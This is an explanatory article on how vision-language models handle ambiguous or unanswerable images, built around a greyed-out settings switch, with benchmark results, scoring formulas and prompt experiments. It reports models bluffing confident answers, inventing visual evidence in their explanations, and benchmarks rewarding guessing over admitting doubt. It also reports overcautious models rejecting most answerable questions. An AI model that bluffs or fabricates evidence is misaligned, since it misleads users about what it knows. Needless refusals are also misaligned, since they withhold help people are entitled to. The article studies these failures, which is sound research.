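# Do vision-language models flag visual ambiguity? The evidence on abstention, and why it is hard to measure

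## What it means to flag an ambiguous image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and operate software from screenshots. In all of these uses, the image sometimes leaves the answer unclear. It may contain an ambiguous cue, which is a visible detail that supports more than one reading or casts doubt on the obvious one. A model flags the cue if its reply describes something in the image as uncertain, whether or not the reply also gives an answer. It abstains if the reply doesn't commit to an answer. Most benchmarks measure abstention, so their results are hard to use as evidence about flagging.

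In a constructed example, a screenshot shows a phone's settings page with five switches. The "Automatic backup" switch has its knob to the right and a coloured track, like the other switches that are on, but the whole switch is slightly paler than its neighbours. The prompt asks whether automatic backup is on and tells the model to list any unknowns. The model replies that it is on and that there are no unknowns.

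Many apps grey out a switch that the user can't currently change, perhaps because an employer's policy has locked it, and in that case the backup runs as shown. The switch could also be grey because a master setting on another page has turned the whole feature off, while this switch keeps its last position. So "on" may well be correct, but the list of unknowns is wrong either way, because the screenshot doesn't rule out that the backup is off and the prompt asked for such uncertainties.

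Switches are a fair example because models find even ordinary ones hard. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a test of on/off controls for AI agents that operate phones, and they attributed part of the difficulty to the small size of the visual detail. To label their data, they had two large VLMs judge each switch with a box drawn around it, and kept a label only where both models agreed. A manual check of 200 samples found that 9% of the on/off labels were still wrong after this filter. The only labels are on and off, so a greyed-out switch has no label of its own.

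### From pixels to a sentence

Most VLMs handle a screenshot in much the same way. Software first shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit, then divides it into a grid of small squares called patches. An image encoder (a neural network for pictures) turns the patches into lists of numbers. The language model receives those lists along with the words of the prompt and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

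Suppose the backup switch is 120 pixels wide, the software halves the image, and each patch measures 14 pixels across. The switch then spans four or five patches. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which does more damage to thin strokes than to an even tint, so a faint "draft" mark across a page may dissolve into the background while a pale switch stays pale. Still, the paleness amounts to a small difference in a few lists of numbers among hundreds or thousands. (Some systems can crop and enlarge part of an image as an extra step, which helps only if something prompts them to do it.)

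The model generates the line about unknowns the same way it generates every other line. Ordinary VLMs have no separate component that tracks unresolved details. "No unknowns" is a probable continuation of the reply, and it may or may not reflect what the encoder extracted from the picture.

### Four sources of doubt

The settings page could leave it unclear whether backup is on in four ways. The evidence may be missing if the screenshot stops just above the backup row. It may be illegible if heavy compression has smeared the row. It may be contradictory if the switch is plainly on but the text beneath it reads "Backup is off". Or it may be open to two readings if everything is sharp and consistent, but the switch is greyed out and could be either on and locked or on in appearance only.

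Benchmarks of unanswerable questions, which the image doesn't contain enough evidence to settle, cover these sources unevenly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduced VAD-R, which has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. Among the unanswerable questions, 52% involved a region that was too small or too coarse, and 44% involved a feature that was blocked or otherwise not visible. A question could have more than one cause. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) introduced MM-AQA, which has 2,079 items based on exam questions and long documents, about half of them altered so that nobody could answer them reliably. Its definition of "unanswerable" explicitly includes cases where several competing answers are equally defensible. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RUMS, a set of about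 650 instructions that look reasonable until one checks them against the picture.

The table roughly matches the benchmarks' categories to the four sources. It leaves out categories that fit none of them, such as instructions that no one could carry out.

| Source of doubt | VAD-R | MM-AQA | RUMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Not present; hidden; out of frame | Missing visual information; evidence removal | Object absence |
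| Illegible | Too small or coarse; unreadable text | Occlusion ambiguity (blur, darkness) | None |
| Contradictory | None | Semantic contradiction | Factual contradiction |
| Open to two readings | None | Adversarial ambiguity | Referential ambiguity |

Even the bottom row doesn't quite cover the greyed-out switch. In RUMS, the ambiguity is in how the instruction relates to the picture. For example, a user asks for "the computer" to be turned off when there are several computers on the desk. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines ambiguity more broadly, to include situations and objects that people can interpret in more than one way. But it classes ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, which no further information can remove, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information. The switch can be read in two ways, but tapping it would probably show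 which reading is right. A model's score on an "ambiguity" category is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the switch.

The source of doubt does seem to affect whether a model abstains. Madhusudhan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that pressed it hard to abstain when in doubt. On altered documents, it abstained on 86.4% of the items where they had removed the evidence, but on only 37.6% of those where they had inserted a contradiction. They suggest that models abstain when evidence is obviously missing, and try to recover an answer when it is present but damaged or contradictory. These results come from one model under one prompt, with 85 contradictory items. Removing evidence also doesn't always lead to such frequent abstention. When they masked or cropped the pictures in exam questions, the same model abstained on just 26.2%, perhaps because a partly masked picture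 still contains plenty of useful information. If their explanation is right, the greyed-out switch should be a difficult case, since it leaves the whole page intact.

### Hedging, flagging and abstaining

The answer "Automatic backup appears to be on" hedges, but a reader can't tell whether "appears" marks a real doubt or is just a habit of phrasing. "Automatic backup shows as on, but the switch is paler than the others and may be disabled" flags the cue and still reports what the screenshot shows. "I can't tell from this screenshot" abstains without explaining why. The flagged answer is the most useful of the three to someone checking their backups.

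A model can correctly abstain without identifying why the question is unanswerable. He and Chen separately scored whether a model was right to answer or abstain and whether the content of its reply was correct. For an unanswerable question, correct content meant correctly explaining what evidence was missing. One method they tested uses the model's first-token scores to detect questions that are probably unanswerable, then inserts a stock apology ending in "because" and leaves the model to supply the reason. With a small model (3 billion parameters), this method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.33% of the time. The content was correct 26.00% of the time, slightly below the same model's 30.00% without the method.

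Scoring rules also treat flagged answers differently, so the same sentence about a pale switch could fail on one benchmark and pass on another. He and Chen used a judge model, which is a language model that classifies another model's free-text response. It had two options, "answers" and "abstains", so a flagged answer had to be classified as one or the other. Madhusudhan and colleagues searched each response for phrases from a fixed list, so a flagged answer counts as abstention if it contains one. Yan and colleagues used a judge model that gives credit for pointing out the hidden problem.

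The wording of the prompt also matters. In spontaneous abstention, the model abstains without being told that it may. In explicit judgement, it answers a direct question about whether the image is sufficient. A request to "list any unknowns" falls between the two because it invites doubts without pointing to a particular detail. Results from the other two kinds of prompt apply to it only loosely.

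### Three routes to "no unknowns"

A model can return an empty list of unknowns because the image encoder's output contains no usable difference between the pale switch and the others. If shrinking the image or using a weak encoder has removed that difference, rewording the prompt won't restore it, though a larger crop might.

The model may also have detected the cue without treating it as significant. If asked to describe the switch, it would write "pale blue" or "slightly faded", but it would not link the fading to a setting that may not be in force. Explaining in the prompt what greyed-out controls mean might help with this, though better resolution wouldn't help much.

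Alternatively, the model may have detected the ambiguity without reporting it. He and Chen hypothesise that standard training rewards substantive replies so heavily that a model tends to answer even when its internal state registers insufficient evidence. A terse output format could have a similar effect if "none" is the usual entry in that slot.

All three routes end in the same two-word reply, so the reply alone can't show which one the model took. Follow-up questions can help somewhat. If a model denies that the backup switch is paler than the one above it, it probably didn't see the cue. If it agrees, that is weaker evidence that it did, because the question named the cue and invited a yes. Choosing images with easily readable cues can also help. One case in *Hidden in Plain Sight* is a shop page whose title advertises a lipstick from one brand while the specification table gives another.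 If both names are in readable print, a model that doesn't mention the conflict is unlikely to have failed simply because it couldn't read them. Yan and colleagues also had models write their reasoning and final answer in separate blocks, and scored each block. GPT-4o, now an old model, identified the problem in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases and in its answer in 17.7%. However, a model may register a cue without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Probes of models' internal activations test for this more directly.

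### History

The problem is older than today's VLMs. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) published over 31,000 photographs that blind people had taken with their phones, each with a spoken question. Crowd workers could mark a photo as too poor to use or a question as unanswerable from the image, and for 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers' answers were that it couldn't be answered. One question asked what temperature an oven was set to, much like asking about a greyed-out switch. In the same year, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to make SQuAD 2.0. The question writers had to make sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer, and for both people and models, about half of all wrong answers to these questions were that answer. *Reliable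 Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) let models that answer questions about images abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. The best models were over 70% accurate, but to keep errors to 1% of the answers they gave, they had to abstain on more than nine in ten questions.

### Judging abstention and confidence

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable cases on which a model abstains. A model that always abstains has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false abstention rate, the share of answerable cases on which the model abstains. When He and Chen asked models for an explicit judgement, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98.7% of the unanswerable questions and 61.6% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 89.4% and 9.9%, respectively. Haiku's higher recall is therefore not enough to show that it is the more careful model.

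Stated confidence, the figure a model writes out when asked, can also be judged in two ways. Calibration is how closely that figure matches how often the model is right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks one class of cases above another. Suppose a model reads 100 switches and gets 80 clear ones right and 20 doubtful ones wrong. If it states 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the doubtful switches. If it states 99% for the clear ones and 97% for the doubtful ones, it is far too confident about the doubtful ones, but a cut-off at 98% would catch all twenty. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen case from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

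Deciding when to abstain depends mainly on how questions rank by confidence. Whitehead and colleagues left out one popular recalibration method because it changes the confidence values but not their order, so it doesn't affect which questions the model skips.

It also matters which two classes a score separates. Whitehead and colleagues wanted to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas He and Chen wanted to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With the greyed-out switch, an answer can be right even though the question can't be answered from the image. If a company policy has locked the backup on, "on" is right and a good estimate of correctness should be high, but the screenshot still doesn't show whether the setting is in force.

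## Theory: how scoring decides whether guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right if it answers "on" for the greyed-out backup switch. Whether it should answer or abstain depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 points and a wrong answer −k points, and let p be the chance of being right. On average, answering then earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

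points. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses no points (k = 0), this threshold is 0, so any chance of being right justifies answering. The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (k = 1), and 75% if it loses three times as many (k = 3). For the switch, answering gains an average of 0.7 points at k = 0 and 0.4 points at k = 1, but loses 0.2 points at k = 3, so abstaining is better there.

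The penalty needed to deter a blind guess depends on the number of options. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so any penalty k above 1/3 gives it a negative expected score. With two options, such as whether a switch is on or off, k has to be above 1. On/off questions about screenshots therefore favour guessing more than most exam formats do.

### The argument that benchmarks teach guessing

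Most well-known benchmarks for language models set k to 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a judge model rate each response on a 10-point scale, but under its instructions the judge could still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

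Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They use this finding to explain why models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods with confidence) after so much work on the problem. Under right-or-wrong marking, an abstention earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Whatever a model believes about a question, at least one plausible answer has some chance of being right, so its best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Developers use such scores to compare models and to choose data and training methods, so they end up favouring whatever produces guessing.

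The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim about developers is empirical, and its main support is how common right-or-wrong marking is. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates two ways a benchmark could have this effect. Developers may choose which model to release by its score, or they may also train on the benchmark's problems with the score as the reward. The paper adds that the argument is strongest for multiple choice, where guessing raises the expected score even if the model knows nothing. With open-ended questions, the model needs at least some idea of the answer.

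*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining, not from weaker factual recall.

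The 2025 paper also argues that hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and that this would happen even if the text contained no errors. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument is less relevant to screenshots. In the switch example, the missing information is on another settings page, and no amount of training text would supply it.

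### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring can't solve the problem because a language model has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks a basis, so it can't tell when to abstain. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that certain contexts trigger. If this is right, penalties could make a model abstain more often, but not on the questions where it should.

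There is some evidence against the strong form of this claim. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training several language models with abstention rewards of different sizes. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. If the models had abstained at random, right answers should have dropped in the same proportion as wrong ones. So these models probably had some usable signal of when they were likely to be wrong, at least on problems with checkable answers. For images, the objection still holds if shrinking the screenshot has erased the paleness of the switch, because no penalty can restore that detail.

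*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for hallucination alongside scoring. The first is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, accepts that models will never be 100% accurate but says they can abstain when they are uncertain. The second explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters prefer responses that agree with them. This is harder to answer, because if raters also like to see "no unknowns", models could learn to write it even if every benchmark penalised guessing.

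Then there is the question of whether the proposed remedy works. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The rule can be a penalty or, equivalently, a payment for abstaining: if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with k = 3. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

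They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce hallucinations by having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With no rule stated, this procedure lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of k = 1, it raised every model's score (Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55).

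That is good evidence for penalties but weaker evidence for announcing them, because the procedure also raised all four scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models. They report a further gain with an open rubric at k = 0, but there the procedure picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so it was a different remedy. Without the procedure, announcing the penalty raised all four models' scores at k = 1, in Grok's case from 0.02 to 0.22. The researchers point out that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

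The argument also applies less directly to flagging than to abstaining, because a flagged response can still contain an answer, as in "Automatic backup shows as on, but the switch may be disabled". If the grader only looks for "on", the flag doesn't change the score, so accuracy-only scoring gives a model no reason to flag. If the grader treats the caveat as a failure to answer, the scoring discourages flagging. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude cases like the greyed-out switch from their theory, because whether the answer is right depends on something that isn't in the prompt.

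### A hundred screenshots

A benchmark that scores the flags themselves can still reward a model for never flagging. Suppose 10 of 100 screenshots are ambiguous. Model A flags none of the 100. Model B flags 8 of the 10 ambiguous screenshots and 18 of the 90 clear ones. Decision accuracy is the share of screenshots that a model correctly flags or correctly leaves unflagged. A is right about all 90 clear screenshots, so it scores 90%. B is right about 8 ambiguous and 72 clear ones, so it scores 80%. A scores higher although it detects none of the ambiguous screenshots. B detects most of them, but only 8 of its 26 flags are right.

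These results depend heavily on how common ambiguity is. In the table, B always flags 80% of the ambiguous screenshots and 20% of the clear ones.

| Share of screenshots that are ambiguous | A's decision accuracy | B's decision accuracy | Share of B's flags that are right | B is the better choice if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 80% | 8% | 12.25 false flags |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 31% | 2.25 false flags |
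| 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 1 false flag |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.25 false flags |

The last column is the break-even rule in another form. When 10% of the screenshots are ambiguous, B avoids 8 misses but adds 18 false flags, so it is worth having if a miss does more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much harm as a false flag. Someone checking backups would probably accept the extra flags, since a miss could mean lost photos and a false flag means opening one more settings page. The extra flags might be too many for someone sorting thousands of screenshots by hand.

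About half the questions in VAD-R and in Madhusudhan and colleagues' benchmark are unanswerable, which corresponds to the bottom row. If 80% of a model's flags are correct on such a benchmark, but only 2% of screenshots in everyday use are ambiguous, then 8% of the same model's flags would be correct in practice.

### Scoring the decision to flag

Three measures are meant to improve on decision accuracy. Researchers use them to score abstention, but they also work for flags if a flag counts as an abstention. In the example with 10 ambiguous screenshots, B has 8 hits, 2 misses, 18 false flags and 72 clear screenshots that it correctly did not flag.

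Abstention F1 combines recall with the share of abstentions that are right:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false flags).

B's F1 score is 16/36, or 0.44. A model that flags everything scores 0.18 here, but would score 0.67 if half the screenshots were ambiguous. F1 therefore rewards indiscriminate flagging on balanced test sets, which researchers tend to build. It also doesn't measure whether the model answers the clear cases correctly.

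The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the flags track the ambiguity, from −1 (always the wrong way round) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect):

MCC = (hits × correctly left alone − misses × false flags) / √(flagged × unflagged × ambiguous × clear).

For B this is (8 × 72 − 2 × 18) / √(26 × 74 × 10 × 90), or 0.41. If a model always flags or never does, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which by convention counts as 0. So the MCC rewards neither strategy, though its value changes with the share of ambiguous cases. This basic form also doesn't account for wrong answers to clear questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues extended it to five outcomes, so that a wrong answer to an answerable question and any answer to an unanswerable one both count as false positives.

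Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, a benchmark of short physics videos, proposed the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention rate).

Accuracy here is the share of answerable cases that the model answers correctly. Suppose B gives no answer when it flags a screenshot, and is right about every clear screenshot it answers. Its accuracy is then 72/90 = 0.80, the difference between the two rates is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and its PECS is 0.48. Model A scores 0 even if it answers every clear screenshot correctly. Pramono and colleagues checked six empty strategies, and all scored 0.

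PECS still slightly rewards random abstention, on average, when the test set is small. A model that abstains at random has the same expected abstention rate on both kinds of case, but chance will make the observed rates differ, and the formula keeps differences in the model's favor while setting the others to 0. The score also depends on how the grader treats flagged answers. If B gave the right answer alongside each of its 18 false flags and the grader credited those answers, its accuracy would be 1.00 and its PECS 0.60.

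The next table compares B with two empty strategies. Figures before the slash are for 10 ambiguous screenshots in 100, and figures after it are for 50.

| Measure | Never flags | Model B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 90% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 50% |
| Abstention recall | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 1 / 1 |
| Abstention F1 | 0 / 0 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.67 |
| MCC | 0 / 0 | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0 / 0 |
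| PECS | 0 / 0 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0 / 0 |

### Scoring confidence

Some tests require a confidence figure with each answer, or derive one from the model's token probabilities (the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced). The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by similar confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0.

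A model that states 70% confidence for every one of 100 screenshots and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, which counts as half. A model can therefore get a perfect ECE by stating its average success rate every time. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence also has an ECE of 0.

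A second model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 50 of the screenshots and gets 45 right. It assigns 50% to its answers on the other 50 and gets 25 right. This model also has 70 right answers and an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.74.

The Brier score does reflect the difference. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always gives 70% confidence gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second model gets 0.17. A model can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. However, when nearly all cases turn out the same way, a model can score well by giving every case the average probability. In the example with 10 ambiguous screenshots, a model that gives every screenshot a 10% chance of being ambiguous gets 0.09. Model B gets 0.20 if its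 flags are treated as certainties. If they are treated as signs of higher risk, with each screenshot assigned the actual rate of ambiguity in its group (31% for flagged screenshots and 3% for the others), the score falls to 0.075.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. The earlier model that gave clear switches 99% confidence and doubtful ones 97% gets a perfect AUROC, although a reader wouldn't take 97% as a warning. AUROC also ignores how many answers are right, so a model with one right answer in 100 gets a perfect score if that answer has the highest confidence.

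A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage when a model answers only above a given confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the second model answers only when its confidence is 90%, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 10%. If it answers everything, its risk is 30%. The model whose confidence is always 70% gives no basis for choosing which questions to answer, so its risk stays at about 30% however many it answers. Reporting risk alone rewards a model that answers a few easy questions and skips the rest, while reporting coverage alone rewards answering everything. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore counts lower coverage as a failure only when it also reports the risk.

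Chandu and colleagues object that accuracy and F1 ignore confidence, that risk and coverage record only whether it passes a threshold, and that ECE doesn't reflect how often the model is right. They propose confidence-weighted accuracy, which includes the model's confidence in the accuracy calculation. In their experiments, this score rose with higher accuracy and fell with higher ECE.

Weighting by confidence can bring back the incentive to bluff. Suppose, in a simplified score, that a right answer earns the model's confidence c and a wrong one loses c. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score is pc − (1 − p)c = c(2p − 1). Whenever p is above 50%, the score is highest at c = 100%, so a model with a 51% chance of being right gains by claiming certainty. The Brier score avoids this because it squares the error, which penalises confident mistakes disproportionately. Confidence-weighted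 accuracy uses token probabilities, so a model can't raise it just by writing "100%", but training that pushes those probabilities towards 0 or 1 might have the same effect. The metric also can't be used with services that return only text, which is one reason Pramono and colleagues designed PECS to work from text alone.

### From incentives to behaviour

The break-even rule applies to a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right and answers so as to maximise its score. Actual models may do neither. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four of their models scored below zero without the double-checking procedure, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well and answered anyway.

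We also can't deduce from a scoring rule whether a model will express its doubts. On TRAPSBench, the best of 16 VLMs had a PECS of only 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention abstention. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured unprompted hedging in text-only models and found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Some of the questions left out what they referred to, much as the screenshot leaves out the page with the master setting. Of the models' 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

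## Experiments that vary how the model is asked

A model that rarely expresses doubt on its own may still do so when prompted to. Three groups tested this in 2026 by giving models the same images with different instructions. The instructions mattered so much that, on the same questions, a model can look careless under one prompt and overcautious under another.

He and Chen tested eight open-weight models, from LLaVA-1.5 (2023) to Qwen3.8 (2026), and three closed models from their developers' cheaper lines: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They used the 300 test questions from VAD-R, half of them unanswerable. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL on MM-AQA, which has 553 items based on exam questions and 1,526 based on long documents. Pramono and colleagues ran 16 models on TRAPSBench: six versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, five of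 GPT-5, three of Qwen3-VL, and two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

TRAPSBench consists of 1,404 matched pairs of test items. The two items in a pair differ only in the change that makes one of them unanswerable. The videos come from a physics simulator, so every answerable question has an exact right answer. In 202 pairs, one video shows the whole scene and the other has an opaque wall that hides the outcome. In another 500, one video stops too early, for example before either side of a seesaw tips, when the question is which side will. In the remaining 702, the video stays the same and the question changes. The unanswerable question may mention a ball of a colour that isn't in the scene, or require a detail that no viewer could observe.

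If a model answers one item in a pair correctly and abstains on the other, it probably abstained because evidence was missing, since both items have the same topic and visual style. The cut-off videos are a slightly weaker test because a model could abstain in response to the abrupt ending instead.

### Asking only the question

When He and Chen gave models just a photograph and a question, the open models abstained on average on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models on 16.3%. No model abstained on more than 23.3% of them. The open models attempted every answerable question, and the closed models attempted 98.0%.

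The VAD-R category closest to the greyed-out switch is "visual attribute", which covers colour, texture and fine-grained visual states. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each abstained on one of the category's 42 unanswerable questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 11. Models did better on questions about where things are, though only 24 of those were unanswerable.

MM-AQA gave similar results. Under the plain prompt, models abstained on between 1.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 4.9% (GPT-5) of unanswerable exam items. On documents, the rates were 2.0% for GPT-5, 3.6% for Qwen and 17.0% for Claude. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that a document's layout sometimes makes it visible that information is missing.

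TRAPSBench had the widest spread, from 3% for GPT-5 Mini to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had the best PECS (0.292). Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% of the answerable questions right and abstained on only 1.5% of them, so its main failing was answering half of the unanswerable ones.

The TRAPSBench prompt could have discouraged abstention, because it told the model that it was part of a robot, that its output would inform real-time control decisions, and that it should finish with an answer. But abstention was also rare on VAD-R, where the prompt contained only the question, so the robot framing can't be the main explanation.

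The scoring may have missed some flags. Pramono and colleagues instructed their judge models to count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. The judge model used by He and Chen would normally do the same, because it counted only refusals based on missing evidence. Some of the other 80–90% of replies may therefore have contained a useful warning.

Many TRAPSBench replies were clearly not cautious, though. Pramono and colleagues classified the errors in about 100 unwarranted answers from each of six models. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of these answers described something that wasn't in the video. Asking a model to explain its answer is therefore a poor safeguard, because the explanation may include invented evidence.

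### Asking whether the image is enough

He and Chen then asked the same models a different question, which they had to answer yes or no: "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" Open models now identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions, and closed models identified 94.9%.

The models also rejected many questions that could be answered from the photograph. The open group accepted 77.2% of answerable questions, down from 100.0%, and the closed group accepted 68.4%, down from 98.0%. Much of the closed group's drop is due to Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected most of the answerable questions in the earlier comparison with GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.8 Flash was between those two, accepting 76.8%.

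Asking for an explicit judgement brought out the models' ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. The closed group's abstention recall exceeded its false abstention rate by 14 percentage points under the plain prompt and by 63 points under explicit judgement. Even Haiku's margin grew, from 11 to 37 points. If the models had only become more likely to say no, their rejections would have risen about equally on both kinds of question.

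Such a check would still produce many false alarms in everyday use. If one image in ten were unanswerable and these rates carried over, only about a quarter of the closed group's rejections would be right, compared with about half of GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-5.4-mini rejected every unanswerable counting question but only two-thirds of the unanswerable questions about visual attributes.

A weakness of the comparison is that the second prompt changes two things at once. It raises the possibility that the image is insufficient, and it stops asking for the answer, so a model can reply "no" without withholding anything the user requested. We can't tell from VAD-R how much each change contributes.

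The scoring is also somewhat circular, because Qwen3.6-27B vetted the unanswerable questions, classified the models' direct replies, and took the test. It caught 96.7% of the unanswerable questions under explicit judgement. This doesn't affect the overall finding much, since models from other families show the same jump. A human expert who checked 100 of the test questions judged 93 of the annotations completely correct.

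In one of He and Chen's examples, a model abstains for the wrong reason. The question asks for the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. He and Chen prompted a small Qwen model to judge first whether the image was sufficient, then either answer or explain. It called the question unanswerable, but its explanation was that the image gave no information about any such billboard, which would mislead someone trying to find the actual problem.

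### Inviting "I don't know"

Pramono and colleagues made a smaller change that separates the two effects better. They still asked for the answer but added one sentence telling the model to respond "I don't know" rather than guess if the evidence was insufficient. In a third version, they left that sentence out and required the reply in JSON, a structured text format, with separate fields for the reasoning and the final answer.

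The table gives results for six of the 16 models. Each cell shows abstention recall, followed by the false abstention rate.

| Model | Standard prompt | JSON form | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% / 1.5% | 54% / 0.9% | 78% / 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% / 1.5% | 28% / 1.3% | 83% / 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% / 0.7% | 16% / 0.5% | 64% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% / 1.4% | 44% / 5.4% | 66% / 2.8% |
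| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% / 2.8% | 46% / 3.7% | 76% / 25.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% / 9.6% | 15% / 5.0% | 46% / 12.7% |

The invitation raised abstention recall for every model, by at least 11 percentage points. The median rise was 1.9-fold among the Gemini and Qwen3-VL models, which take video directly, and 2.6-fold with the GPT-5 models included. The GPT-5 models received the frames as separate images and started from lower rates. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed for most models. The best PECS rose to 0.568, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget.

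For a few models, the improvement came with more false abstentions than it did for the others. When invited to abstain, Gemma did so on about a quarter of the answerable questions. The small Qwen3-VL 8B's false abstentions rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, which cancelled nearly all of its gain in PECS.

Madhusudhan and colleagues applied much more pressure. In their strongest prompt, they warned that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" if the model made mistakes, and told it to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. GPT-5's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 37.2% on unanswerable exam items, and from 2.0% to 53.5% on documents. On TRAPSBench, the single calm sentence had taken GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort from 9% to 57%. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but permission to express uncertainty seems to explain much of the increase, and the threats may add little. Testing both wordings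 on the same items would settle this.

The threatening prompt reduced accuracy on answerable items less than one might expect. On exam items, accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and by less than 3 points for the other two models tested on them. On documents, GPT-5's accuracy fell by less, and Qwen's rose slightly.

### Changing what the reply must contain

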